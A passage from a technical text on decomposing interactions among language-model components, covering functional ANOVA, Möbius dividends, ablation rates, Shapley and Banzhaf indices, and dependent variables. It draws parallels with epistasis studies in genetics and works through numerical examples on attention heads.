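MacLeod and colleagues take the first of these approaches in their generalized Wick decomposition. A component's possible values are the activations it has on a chosen set of prompts, and averaging over a component means replacing its activation with ones from randomly drawn prompts. For two components with activations x₁ and x₂ on the prompt of interest, the interaction term is

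f(x₁, x₂) − E₁ − E₂ + 2E₁|₂ − E₁₂.

Here E₁ is the average output when only the first activation is redrawn, and E₂ is the average when only the second is. In E₁|₂ the two replacements come from separately drawn prompts, and in E₁₂ they come from the same prompt. If the activations are independent, drawing them together or separately makes no difference, so E₁|₂ = E₁₂ = μ and the formula becomes

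f(x₁, x₂) − E₁ − E₂ + μ,

which is the functional ANOVA term f₁₂. When f is the product x₁x₂, for instance, this equals (x₁ − E[X₁])(x₂ − E[X₂]). The interaction is then large when both activations are far from their averages and zero when either is at its average.

This approach gives each prompt its own set of terms, which could be useful for monitoring. MacLeod and colleagues propose measuring the terms on inputs that people have checked thoroughly and comparing them with the terms on new inputs. A new interaction would suggest that the model was doing something qualitatively different, even if no single component looked unusual.

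A component can have very different indices when treated as a switch and when treated as an activation. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing the head would damage the output, so its index as a switch would be high, but its index as an activation would be zero because replacing its activation with one from another prompt would change nothing. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) uses the gap between swapping and zeroing to separate components that carry content from those that are merely necessary for the computation.

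### Months as variables

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses properties of the prompt as the variables. In its main task, the prompt gives the start and end months of one interval and the start month of another of equal length, and the model must supply the month when the second ends. If the first interval runs from January to March and the second starts in May, the answer is July. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the three months in the prompt, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is M₃ + (M₂ − M₁), modulo 12.

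The experiment is a full factorial design with three factors, each a month of the year, which gives 1,728 prompts. The experimenters repeated it ten times with different names, dates and words for the event. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. They split this vector into a mean, a term for each of the three months, three pairwise terms and a three-way term. The definitions are the same as for a single number, with squared length in place of the square. Every combination of months occurs equally often, so the months are independent and the variances of the terms add up to the total variance.

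The decomposition suits this task because the quantities the model needs can appear only in interaction terms. Any function of the difference M₂ − M₁ has the same average over all twelve values of M₂ for every M₁, so it contributes nothing to the single-month terms. For the same reason, a function of the answer can appear only in the three-way term.

In the middle layers, the M₁M₂ term depended mainly on the difference between the two months, which does not appear in the prompt. Its share of the variance peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of the three-way term rose sharply and that term became organised by the answer. The model appears to first compute the length of the interval and then add it to the third month.

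A large or well-organised term might have no effect on the output, so the experimenters also tested the terms by intervention. They subtracted one term from the activation at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and counted how often the correct month was among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the unmodified model, the correct month was in the top three for 85.4% of prompts with three different months.

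| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| M₁M₂ | Largest loss at layers 15–17 | Preserves accuracy until about layer 17 |
| M₂M₃ and M₃M₁ | Little loss at any layer | Sharp loss from about layer 15 |
| M₁M₂M₃ | Sharp loss after layer 17 | Beats the unmodified model in later layers |

The M₂M₃ and M₃M₁ terms were also strongly organised by the difference between their months, yet removing them hardly mattered, so this structure alone does not show that a term is important. Control prompts suggest that it can arise just from having two months in the same prompt. When months appeared in a simple list, with nothing to calculate, the pairwise terms could still be organised by difference, although their shares of the variance were small. The three-way term stayed close to zero in all the controls.

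Two further experiments support the two-step account. Removing the M₁M₂ term at layer 15 prevented the usual rise of the three-way term at layer 18, so the later step depends on the earlier one. Changing the M₁M₂ term to represent a longer or shorter interval also moved the model's answer in the expected direction. The two steps occurred in the same order in seven models from four families, and in tasks about weekdays, musical notes and, for the Llama models, hours.

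The success of the three-way term on its own is harder to explain. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms interfere with the answer in the last few layers. This is plausible, but the three-way term comes from averaging over all the prompts. The intervention therefore gives the model a cleaner signal than it could have extracted from one prompt.

The main analysis also departs slightly from the conditions of the proof. Prompts that repeat a month produced unusually large interaction vectors, so the experimenters computed the terms from all 1,728 prompts but left out those with repeats when reporting the shares. In the remaining 1,320 prompts the months are not independent, because knowing one rules it out for the others, so the shares need not add up to exactly 1. The general pattern held when the experimenters included the repeats. The number of prompts required is a more serious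 limit on the method, since adding a fourth month would raise it to 20,736 per repetition.

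## When ANOVA terms equal Möbius dividends

The interaction between heads A and B is −4 with C intact and −2 on average over C's states. The −4 is a Möbius dividend, and the −2 is a functional ANOVA contrast. In cooperative game theory, a Möbius dividend, also called a Harsanyi dividend, is the part of a group's earnings that no smaller group within it accounts for. Papers describe both numbers as interactions, so readers need to know when they agree.

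### Dividends as coefficients

Starting from the intact model, the dividend of a set S of components is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) Y(L),

where the sum runs over every set L inside S, from the empty set to S itself. Components outside S stay intact throughout. For a single head, the dividend is the effect of ablating it in the intact model. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. The eight-run table gives these values:

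| Set | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 8 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The output Y(T) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of T. Möbius inversion turns that sum into the formula for m(S), and Fumagalli and colleagues note that the dividends are the only numbers that add up to the outputs in this way.

The dividends are also the coefficients of a polynomial. Let z_A be 1 when head A is ablated and 0 when it is intact, and likewise for B and C. Then

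Y = 8 − z_A − z_B − 6z_C − 4z_A z_B + z_A z_C + z_B z_C + 4z_A z_B z_C.

A product of switches equals 1 only when every head in it is ablated, so the result of each run is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of its ablated set. Ablating A and C, for example, gives 8 − 1 − 6 + 1 = 2.

### The contrast at any ablation rate

Suppose the experimenter ablates each head independently with probability p. To find the interaction between A and B, we take the alternating sum of the polynomial over the four states of the two heads. Every term that lacks z_A or z_B cancels, which leaves −4 + 4z_C. The average of z_C is p, so a(AB) = −4 + 4p.

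The same steps work for any set S. The alternating sum removes every term whose set T does not contain S, and it replaces the switches in S with 1 in the terms that remain. Each remaining term still has |T| − |S| switches. Because the switches are independent, the average of their product is p to that power, so

a(S) = Σ m(T) p^(|T|−|S|),

where the sum runs over every set T that contains S, including S itself.

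| Contrast | Formula | Rate near 0 | Rate 1/2 | Rate near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and likewise B | −1 − 3p + 4p² | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | −6 + 2p + 4p² | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| AB | −4 + 4p | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| AC, and likewise BC | 1 + 4p | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| ABC | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The functional ANOVA term is a(S) times the product of (z − p) over the heads in S. At rate 1/2, with A and B both ablated, the AB term is −2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = −0.5, as before.

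As p approaches 0, every term in the formula except m(S) vanishes, so each contrast becomes its dividend. We have to take a limit because at p = 0 every run is intact and there is no variance to divide up. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* reaches the same limit for models that predict what a protein or a stretch of DNA does from its sequence. In these models, many different sets of parameters give identical predictions, and a "gauge" is a rule for choosing one of them. The paper explains that averaging over a distribution concentrated on the unmutated sequence gives parameters that measure changes from that sequence, just as dividends measure changes from the intact model.

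At other rates, the contrast for a set S equals its dividend if no larger set containing S has a nonzero dividend. No larger set contains the set of all components, so its contrast equals its dividend at every rate. This is why the interaction was always −4 when A and B were the only heads.

An ANOVA term can also equal its dividend because interaction terms cancel. At a rate of 3/4, the main effect of A is −1 − 2.25 + 2.25 = −1, the same as its dividend, although A is part of three interactions. Agreement at one rate is therefore weak evidence that higher-order terms are absent. Measuring at a second rate would reveal them here, since the main effect is −1.5 at rate 1/2.

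Components can have different ablation rates. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) shows that the contrast for S does not depend on the rates of the components in S. The interaction between A and B is therefore −4 + 4p_C, where p_C is the ablation rate of C. An experimenter could ablate A and B half the time, leave C intact, and obtain exactly −4.

### What a regression estimates

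The way a regression codes its factors has the same effect as the ablation rate. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) shows that when a regression subtracts a constant from each 0/1 factor before multiplying the factors together, the constant sets the weights for averaging over the other factors. Subtracting 0 gives the dividends, and subtracting 1/2 gives the contrasts at rate 1/2. Subtracting 0.1 would give A a main effect of −1.26, which is its average effect when each other head is off a tenth of the time.

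When the regression includes every interaction, the coding determines what the coefficients mean, even if some cells have more runs than others. A researcher with data for every cell can therefore report both dividends and averages from the same runs.

This changes when the regression leaves out interactions. With 0/1 coding and equal weight on all eight cells, omitting the three-way term changes the coefficient for A and B from −4 to −2. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that, in general, the coefficients at the highest order kept in the regression equal the averaged interactions. Lower-order coefficients match neither the dividends nor the averaged effects. The coefficient for A becomes −2, although its dividend is −1 and its main effect is −1.5. A paper that fits only main effects and pairs with 0/1 coding should not present its coefficients as effects in the intact model.

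### The fully ablated anchor

At a rate near 1, the contrast for S compares runs in which every other component is ablated. Its anchor is the fully ablated state, meaning that all the components under study are off while the rest of the network still runs. Game theorists usually start from this end, with no players present, and add them one at a time. To match their convention, let w be 1 for an intact head and 0 for an ablated one. As with the Fourier coefficients, this reverses the sign of the contrasts for sets with an odd number of heads. The polynomial becomes

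Y = 2 + 5w_A w_C + 5w_B w_C − 4w_A w_B w_C.

This describes the same network in four terms instead of eight and is easier to interpret. No head contributes anything by itself. A and C together add 5 to the output, B and C together add 5, and the two routes overlap by 4.

The number of terms depends heavily on the anchor, so a claim that a network has few interactions is incomplete unless it states the anchor. If A and B needed five heads like C, the polynomial from the ablated anchor would still have four terms, but the one from the intact anchor would have 128, one for each subset of the seven heads. The intact anchor gives fewer terms when heads back each other up. If any one of five heads were enough to keep the output at 8, and losing all five brought it down to 2, the intact anchor would give one term besides the constant, while the ablated anchor would give 31.

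Papers do not always make the anchor clear. *SPEX* first defines S as the set of masked words and soon after as the set of words left in place. The change does not affect the size of the Fourier coefficients, but it swaps the anchor of the dividends. For heads A and B, the two definitions would give dividends of −4 and 0.

### Averages over rates, and two conversion errors

At rate 1/2, the contrast is the Banzhaf interaction index. Other indices are averages of the contrast over several rates. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) shows that if all components share one rate that varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the average contrast is the Shapley interaction index. This averaging replaces p^k in the formula with 1/(k + 1). If each component instead has its own rate, and these vary independently, the average is the Banzhaf index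 again.

For a single component, the Shapley index is the Shapley value, a widely used way to divide credit. In the eight-run table, it is −1.17 for A, −1.17 for B and −3.67 for C. These add up to −6, the joint effect of ablating all three heads. The main effects at rate 1/2 add up to −7, so they cannot be shares of the joint effect.

Software often computes Fourier coefficients first and converts them into these indices, so the conversion factors need to be right. In the Fourier expansion, each switch contributes a factor of +1 or −1, and turning it on changes that factor by −2. An alternating sum over S therefore multiplies the terms that contain S by (−2)^|S|. At rate 1/2, any other switches in a term average to zero, so only the term for S itself survives:

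Banzhaf interaction of S = (−2)^|S| F(S).

The appendix of *SPEX* derives the same result in more steps, using the dividends. Butler and colleagues cite that appendix for their conversion table, and the table's entry for the Möbius dividend includes the correct power, so the faulty −2F(T) is probably a copying error. The error does not affect the head-pruning results, because the method chooses heads directly from the Fourier coefficients.

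A summary table in *SPEX* has a similar mistake. Its formula for the Shapley value omits a factor of −2 that the derivation in the appendix includes. When switches are on for intact heads, the table's formula gives −0.58 for head A instead of the correct 1.17.

### ANOVA terms at a single input

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a functional ANOVA term, evaluated at one input, is always a dividend, which seems to contradict the conditions for equality.

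Their proof turns the averages of functional ANOVA into a game. For a fixed input x₀, the payoff of a set S is the average output when the variables in S keep their values from x₀ and the others vary. The ANOVA terms are defined so that this payoff equals the sum of the terms for all subsets of S, evaluated at x₀. Dividends are the only numbers that sum over subsets to give the payoffs, so the terms at x₀ equal the dividends.

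Take the input to be the state in which all three heads are ablated, and let the heads outside S vary at rate 1/2. The payoffs are then 4 for the empty set, 3.25 for A, 3.25 for B and 2 for the pair. The dividend of the pair is

2 − 3.25 − 3.25 + 4 = −0.5,

which is the AB term found earlier. Both −0.5 and −4 are therefore dividends of A and B, but they belong to different games. In the game that gives −4, every head outside the group is intact. In the game that gives −0.5, a coin toss decides the state of each one. It is correct to call any ANOVA term a dividend in this sense, but that does not make it an interaction in the intact model.

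Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions of functional ANOVA by how they treat the variables outside S.

| Version | Variables outside S |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed at chosen reference values |
| Marginal | Vary as they do overall, whatever the values of S |
| Conditional | Vary as they do when S has its given values |

The baseline version gives the dividends m(S) when the reference is the intact state and the input is the fully ablated state. The marginal version gives the ANOVA terms used so far. The conditional version differs from the marginal version only when the variables depend on each other.

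The baseline version also reproduces the marginal one when the variables are independent, the function is multilinear (a sum of products in which no variable appears squared), and each variable's reference value is its average. The polynomial in the switches is multilinear, so the ANOVA terms at rate 1/2 are dividends measured from an imaginary model with every switch set to 1/2. Putting 1/2 into the polynomial gives 4, the mean of the eight runs. A real network with each head's output scaled by half need not produce 4, because the polynomial describes only the on/off runs.

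If the variables are independent and the payoff of S is the variance of the output after averaging it over the variables outside S, then the dividend of S is the variance of its ANOVA term. So the eight-run variance table, with 4 for C and 0.25 for A and B together, also lists the dividends of this game.

### The same choice in genetics

Geneticists choose between the two definitions when they study epistasis, the interaction between mutations. Biochemists usually measure epistasis from one reference protein, which gives dividends. Some evolutionary biologists average over every combination of the other mutations. Poelwijk and colleagues show that each set of numbers is a linear transform of the same measurements, so a researcher can convert either set into the other without losing information.

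The main example in Poelwijk and colleagues uses a PDZ domain, a part of a protein that binds to a short stretch of another molecule, its ligand. Two mutations, G330T and H372A, change the protein, and a third, T-2F, changes the ligand. The measurements are binding energies in kilocalories per mole, and lower energy means tighter binding.

| | Original protein | G330T | H372A | G330T and H372A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
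| Original ligand | −8.17 | −7.58 | −6.13 | −6.24 |
| T-2F ligand | −5.96 | −7.70 | −7.67 | −8.45 |

These eight energies give two quite different sets of effects.

| Mutations | From the original pair | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| G330T | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| H372A | 2.05 | 0.23 |
| T-2F | 2.22 | −0.41 |
| G330T and H372A | −0.70 | 0.13 |
| G330T and T-2F | −2.33 | −1.50 |
| H372A and T-2F | −3.76 | −2.92 |
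| All three | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The formula for the contrast at rate 1/2 converts the first column into the second. For H372A it gives 2.05 + (−0.70 − 3.76)/2 + 1.67/4 = 0.24, which matches the second column apart from rounding. The three-way interaction is the same in both columns because there is no fourth mutation to average over.

H372A weakens binding to the original ligand by about 2 kilocalories per mole, but it strengthens binding to the mutated ligand by 1.71. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the effect of H372A depends on the ligand, and that the mutation does not determine binding in general. That is sensible given the whole table, but a reader who saw only the average of 0.23 would think the mutation hardly matters. The large interaction with T-2F reveals its role.

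### Local or averaged interactions

The main argument for averaging is that a dividend can reflect a peculiarity of one reference state. Poelwijk and colleagues argue that averaged effects show how well a finding carries over from one system to another, which is usually why researchers study mutations. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* makes the related point that effects measured relative to a reference protein give accurate predictions for similar proteins but poor ones for others.

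The eight-run table shows the same trade-off. Suppose a researcher drops the three-way term and keeps the main effects and pairwise interactions. With dividends, the predictions are exact for seven runs, but the prediction for the fully ablated model is −2 when the true output is 2. With the terms for rate 1/2, every prediction is off by 0.5. The mean squared error is 2 for the dividends and 0.25 for the rate-1/2 terms. *Gaugefixer*, a later paper on the gauges used in biology, describes the general principle. In the gauges it calls hierarchical, lower-order terms explain as much of the variance as they can, and the chosen distribution determines which sequences count towards that variance.

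The choice can also affect how complicated a system appears. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that biologists have overestimated high-order epistasis because reference-based methods turn measurement noise and small local quirks into widespread interactions. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that the new reference-free method fits exactly the same functions as the reference-based least-squares fits in many of the original studies, so the two sides disagree only about how to interpret the parameters. This equivalence counters the claim that the new fits revealed simpler proteins, but it doesn't settle which parameters are more useful. Equivalent descriptions can still differ greatly in length, as with the 4 and 128 terms above.

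Dividends have the advantage of describing a model close to the state in which people use it. They also take little compute, since the dividend of a pair needs only four runs, however many other components the network has. All the single and pairwise dividends for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 10,441 runs, one for each way of ablating at most two heads.

Poelwijk and colleagues favour averaging, but they acknowledge that most combinations of mutations would probably produce a nonfunctional protein, and that averages over such proteins are of little use for understanding natural ones. They suggest averaging over variants that still work, but finding those variants is difficult.

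The size of this problem depends on the ablation rate p. If A and B need five heads like C, the interaction between A and B averages −4(1 − p)^5, which is −0.125 at rate 1/2, −2.36 at rate 0.1 and −3.80 at rate 0.01. An experimenter who averages at rate 1/2 could easily miss the backup pair.

Averaging makes more sense for proteins than for language models, because evolution has produced many working variants of most proteins, while a language model normally runs with all its heads on. Dividends from the intact state are the better default for explaining how the model produces its outputs. Averages at a low ablation rate are useful for checking whether that explanation still holds under moderate damage, and rates near 1/2 are better for predicting the output of heavily pruned models.

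Poelwijk and colleagues also describe averaging only over the states an experiment covers, as a compromise when it stops at a certain number of mutations. With at most two heads ablated at a time, the simple effects of A are −1, −5 and 0, which average −2. This average includes the −5 that exposes the backup but leaves out the comparison that requires the fully ablated model.

The fully ablated anchor instead measures what a component can do without the others. Fumagalli and colleagues give an example with words in place of heads, in which a language model scores the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the score when all the other words are absent. It raises the score when they are present, and only this second effect describes how the model treats "but" in this sentence.

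### What pairwise averages hide

In *Epistasis and Shapes of Fitness Landscapes*, Beerenwinkel, Pachter and Sturmfels object that analysis of variance misses the combinatorial structure of interactions. In one example, they use log-scale measurements of how well HIV reproduces with different combinations of three mutations, and calculate the interaction for each pair of mutations with and without the third.

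| Pair | Third mutation absent | Third mutation present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L90M and M184V | 0.300 | −0.421 | −0.061 |
| L90M and T215Y | 0.175 | −0.545 | −0.185 |
| M184V and T215Y | 0.682 | −0.039 | 0.322 |

Each pair of mutations interacts positively without the third and negatively with it. The average interaction over all three pairs is only 0.025, which Beerenwinkel and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. This average alone would suggest that the mutations act independently. The reversal is uncertain, since only two of the six separate interactions were statistically significant.

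An average can also have the opposite sign from the dividend. In data on fruit flies with five mutations, one pair's interaction is +0.692 when the other three mutations are absent, but it is negative in six of the eight possible backgrounds and averages −0.78 over all eight.

Beerenwinkel and colleagues propose examining a larger collection of signed sums, which they call circuits (a mathematical term unrelated to circuits in neural networks). Each sum is zero whenever the effects add and uses as few runs as possible. There are twenty circuits for three factors. Six are the pairwise interactions with the third factor held fixed. For the three heads, these are −4 and 0 for A and B, and 1 and 5 for each pair that includes C. Another circuit is the additivity check that MacLeod and colleagues suggest, with the sign reversed.

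Some of the remaining sums treat two factors as one. To compare A and B as a unit with C, the calculation is

Y(∅) − Y(AB) − Y(C) + Y(ABC) = 8 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 6.

Ablating the unit, C or everything lowers performance by 6 in each case, so the unit and C are perfectly in series. This is harder to see from the dividends of 1 or the averages of 3 for AC and BC.

The objection does not apply to a complete functional ANOVA. All twenty sums are combinations of the three pairwise contrasts and the three-way contrast, so reporting all four contrasts loses no information. The problem arises when a paper reports only pairwise averages or pools them into a single number.

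The signs of the twenty sums also sort three-factor systems into 74 types, which Beerenwinkel and colleagues call shapes. Four factors give 87,959,448 shapes, so a catalogue of them would be little help with a circuit of 26 heads. Individual sums are still practical for a circuit that size, because comparing one group of heads with another takes only four runs.

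## Three kinds of dependence among components

The variances of functional ANOVA terms add up to the total variance only if the variables are independent. In a neural network, "dependence" can mean three things. An experimenter may tend to ablate two heads in the same runs. Two heads may respond to the same words, so their activations rise and fall together across prompts. Or one head may read what another has written to the residual stream. These cause different problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

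### Dependent ablation assignments

Suppose the two redundant heads, A and B, sit in the same layer, and an experimenter often ablates the whole layer at once.

| State | Y | Share of runs, independent | Share of runs, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 8 | 25% | 40% |
| Only A ablated | 7 | 25% | 10% |
| Only B ablated | 7 | 25% | 10% |
| Both ablated | 2 | 25% | 40% |

The simplest estimate of A's effect is the mean output of the runs with A ablated minus the mean output of the runs with A intact. With independent assignments, the difference is 4.5 − 7.5 = −3, which is the main effect. With linked assignments, it is 3 − 7.8 = −4.8. The extra −1.8 comes from B, which is ablated in 80% of the runs where A is ablated but in only 20% of the runs where A is intact.

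A regression that includes both heads returns the estimate to −3. A's estimated effect therefore depends on whether the regression includes B when the assignments are linked, but it is −3 either way when they are independent and use ±1 codes. The difference matters most when a researcher fits a few terms to data on many components, because omitting any term can bias the estimates of those that remain.

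The ANOVA terms still exist for linked assignments, but they are no longer all orthogonal. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for on/off variables with any distribution. For each set of variables, it divides the product of their ±1 codes by the probability of their joint state. A regression on the resulting functions gives the terms. In the linked runs, the mean is 5.4, and A and B each contribute +1.5 when intact and −1.5 when ablated. The interaction term is −0.4 when the heads are in the same state and +1.6 when they differ.

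| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A's term | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Variance of B's term | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Variance of the interaction term | 1 | 0.64 |
| Twice the covariance of A's and B's terms | 0 | 2.70 |
| Variance of the output | 5.5 | 7.84 |

The interaction's share of the variance falls from 18% to 8%, although the network and its four outputs are the same. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines Sobol indices that still sum to 1 in this situation. Each index is a term's variance plus its covariances with the other terms, divided by the total variance. Here the indices are 45.9% each for A and B and 8.2% for the interaction. They are not shares in the ordinary sense, because an index can be negative if the covariances are negative and large.

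The problem is worse when some combinations never occur. If the experimenter always ablates A and B together, the only outputs are 8 and 2, and any division of the −6 between A, B and their interaction fits the data. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard rule for choosing one decomposition in this case. They suggest a regression with a penalty on large or numerous coefficients, but a penalty on squared coefficients would divide the effect equally between A and B, whatever each head does. It is safer to treat the layer as a single factor with an effect of −6 and make no claims about the individual heads.

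Ablating a fixed number of randomly drawn components in each run also makes the assignments dependent. Suppose every run on the three-head network ablates exactly one head, and the output is 7 when that head is A, 7 when it is B and 2 when it is C. The mean output is 7 with A ablated and 4.5 with A intact, so ablating A appears to raise the output by 2.5, although none of A's simple effects is positive. The comparison is misleading because every run that leaves A intact ablates another head, and half of those runs ablate C.

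In general, this design measures the effect of ablating A instead of some other component. This is still a problem with 144 heads, even though the correlation between any two assignments is only −1/143. If the effects add, the estimate for A is its own effect minus the average effect of the other 143 heads.

Tossing a separate coin for each component solves all of these problems. It works however strongly the activations are correlated, because whether a head is off depends only on its coin toss, not on the prompt. Even if two heads copied the same name with the same strength on every prompt, their switches would be independent. A researcher who already has runs with linked assignments can weight each run by the inverse of its combination's frequency. This restores the estimate of −3 in the example, but it requires some runs of every combination.

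### Correlated activations

Choosing which components to ablate by independent coin tosses does not make the variables independent when they are the activations themselves, as in the generalized Wick decomposition of MacLeod and colleagues. The prompts determine the distribution of the activations, and heads that respond to the same name will have correlated activations.

Fumagalli and colleagues show the consequences with a linear function of two normally distributed variables. The simplest version is f = x₁ + x₂, where the variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. In this function, the effect of one variable does not depend on the other.

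Marginal averaging fixes x₁ and averages over the values x₂ takes across all prompts. Those values average to 0, so the term for x₁ is x₁. Likewise, the term for x₂ is x₂, and there is no interaction.

Conditional averaging fixes x₁ and lets x₂ vary only over prompts that have this value of x₁. Among those prompts the average of x₂ is rx₁, so the main effects are (1 + r)x₁ and (1 + r)x₂. These add up to more than f when both variables are positive and r > 0, and the interaction term has to make up the difference:

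x₁ + x₂ − (1 + r)x₁ − (1 + r)x₂ = −r(x₁ + x₂).

With r = 0.8 and both activations equal to 1, the terms are 1.8, 1.8 and −1.6. The −1.6 corrects for counting the shared part of the two activations twice. The variances of the terms are 3.24, 3.24 and 2.30, which do not sum to the variance of f, 3.6. The dividends of the variance do sum to 3.6, but the dividend of the pair is −2.88 because the covariances of the terms distort it, as Fumagalli and colleagues prove.

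Conditional averaging can even assign a main effect to a component that does not affect the output. If f = x₁, for example, the main effect of x₂ is still rx₂. A head could appear important only because its activation is correlated with that of a head that matters.

Marginal averaging avoids these errors, but it runs the network on combinations of activations that the network may never produce. Suppose r = 0.95. On natural prompts, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1 about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 48% when their values come from separate prompts. If a change to the network altered its output only when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1, users would almost never notice and the conditional terms would hardly move, but the marginal terms could change completely.

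So a researcher has to choose between testing the network under unnatural conditions and reporting interactions that the function does not contain. The choice depends on the question. Conditional terms describe how well an activation predicts the output, and a monitor that could read only x₁ should predict (1 + r)x₁. Marginal averaging is the better starting point for questions about what a component causes, provided that the researcher checks how far the combinations of activations differ from natural ones.

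### Decompositions for dependent variables

In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a decomposition that avoids both problems for x₁ + x₂. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea to Stone (1994) and state it as a least-squares problem. The terms must add up to f as closely as possible over the natural distribution, and each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its variables. The interaction term, for example, must be uncorrelated with anything computed from x₁ alone or from x₂ alone.

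This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. It allows the terms for x₁ and x₂ to be correlated, so x₁ + x₂ decomposes into x₁ and x₂ with no interaction. If the variables are independent, the result is ordinary functional ANOVA. The terms of −0.4 and +1.6 for the linked ablations come from the same decomposition.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) describe the geometry in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are arrows of length 1 with an acute angle between them. Conditional averaging drops a perpendicular from the tip of x₁ + x₂ to the line through x₁. It lands at 1 + r, because x₂ points partly in the same direction as x₁. An oblique projection instead moves parallel to x₂ until it meets the line, landing at 1. The paper shows that oblique projections give the terms for any number of variables, and that the terms are all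 mutually orthogonal only if the variables are independent.

The choice of method matters more when the function contains an interaction. These are the interaction terms for a sum and for a product of the same two normal variables, where c = r/(1 + r²).

| Method | Interaction in x₁ + x₂ | Interaction in x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 0 | x₁x₂ + r |
| Conditional averaging | −r(x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ − r(x₁² + x₂²) + r |
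| Generalized Wick | 0 | x₁x₂ − r |
| Hooker | 0 | x₁x₂ − r − c(x₁² + x₂² − 2) |

Hooker's decomposition moves part of the product into the main effects. When r is close to 1, x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, so x₁² predicts x₁x₂ well and leaves little for the interaction term. The main effects account for 95% of the variance of x₁x₂ at r = 0.8 and none of it at r = 0. A small interaction share in this decomposition therefore does not show that the network treats the two activations additively, because the prompts may rarely have separated them.

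The generalized Wick decomposition of MacLeod and colleagues accounts for the correlation by changing the constant at the end of the interaction term. Marginal averaging adds E₁₂, where both replacement activations come from the same prompt. The Wick formula instead adds 2E₁|₂ − E₁₂, where the activations in E₁|₂ come from separate prompts. For the product, this makes the interaction term average zero over natural prompts, compared with 2r under marginal averaging. The Wick formula still requires runs with mismatched activations, so it does not avoid unnatural combinations.

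MacLeod and colleagues call the difference E₁₂ − E₁|₂ the generalized covariance. It is zero for the sum at any correlation and equals r for the product, so it is useful for checking whether a correlation matters for a particular network. The experimenter replaces both activations, first with values from the same prompt and then with values from two different prompts, and compares the average outputs. A clear difference shows that the correlation matters, but a difference of zero could also result from effects that cancel.

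Hooker's decomposition is unique only if the dependence is not too strong, and later work has relaxed the conditions. Chastaing and colleagues require that, however the variables are divided into two groups, every combination of values be at least some fixed fraction as common as it would be if the groups were independent. Correlated normal variables fail this test. With a positive correlation, for example, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −5 occur together far less often than they would under independence, and the ratio is smaller still for more extreme combinations. Il Idrissi and colleagues require only that no group of variables completely determines another and that a matrix built from their correlations is well behaved. Two normal variables meet these conditions if r is strictly between −1 and 1. Ferrere and colleagues (2026) return to a stricter condition, that the density stays above some positive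 minimum, which gives them explicit functions from which ordinary least squares can estimate the terms.

Neural networks can violate even the weaker conditions. An MLP layer computes its output from the residual stream, so the token embedding and the outputs of earlier components determine that output exactly. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives a formula that still works when some variables determine others. In that case, however, many decompositions fit equally well. Preferring the one with the simplest interactions, as the paper does, is reasonable but provides no evidence about the network.

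Small samples cause a similar problem. The activation of a head in GPT-2 small is a vector of 64 numbers, and two different prompts hardly ever produce exactly the same one. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, head A's activation would therefore identify the prompt, and with it the activation of every other component. Conditional averaging would then average over a single prompt and attribute the entire output to head A, and it would do the same for head B. Any practical version has to treat similar activations as equal.

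Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, apply oblique projections to trained networks, using input features or the channels of an image model as the variables. For each input feature, they run the network once with only that feature at its real value and the others at their averages, and once with every feature except that one at its real value. The last hidden layer's activations in the first run define a subspace for the feature, and those in the second define a subspace for everything else. Projecting the predictions onto the feature's subspace, parallel to the other one, gives the feature's contribution.

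The paper tested NObSP on a sum of known functions, such as |x₁| and x₂³. NObSP recovered the functions with a score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, a standard method based on Shapley values. The test contained no interactions, and NObSP can't identify which variables interact because it puts all interactions into a single remainder. When features are strongly correlated, setting one to an extreme value and the rest to their averages is an unlikely combination, although the paper presents the method as a way to avoid such combinations. The projection is unique only if the two subspaces share only the zero vector. Otherwise, the method uses the solution with the smallest coefficients.

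### An error bound for swapped activations

Guo and colleagues encounter the same dependence when they estimate Sobol indices for transformer components. They replace a component's activation with one from another prompt and divide the mean squared change in the output by twice the output's variance. This would be the total index if the activations were independent. They bound the error as

|ST − ST*| ≤ (16Bε_int + 3ε_dep)/v₀.

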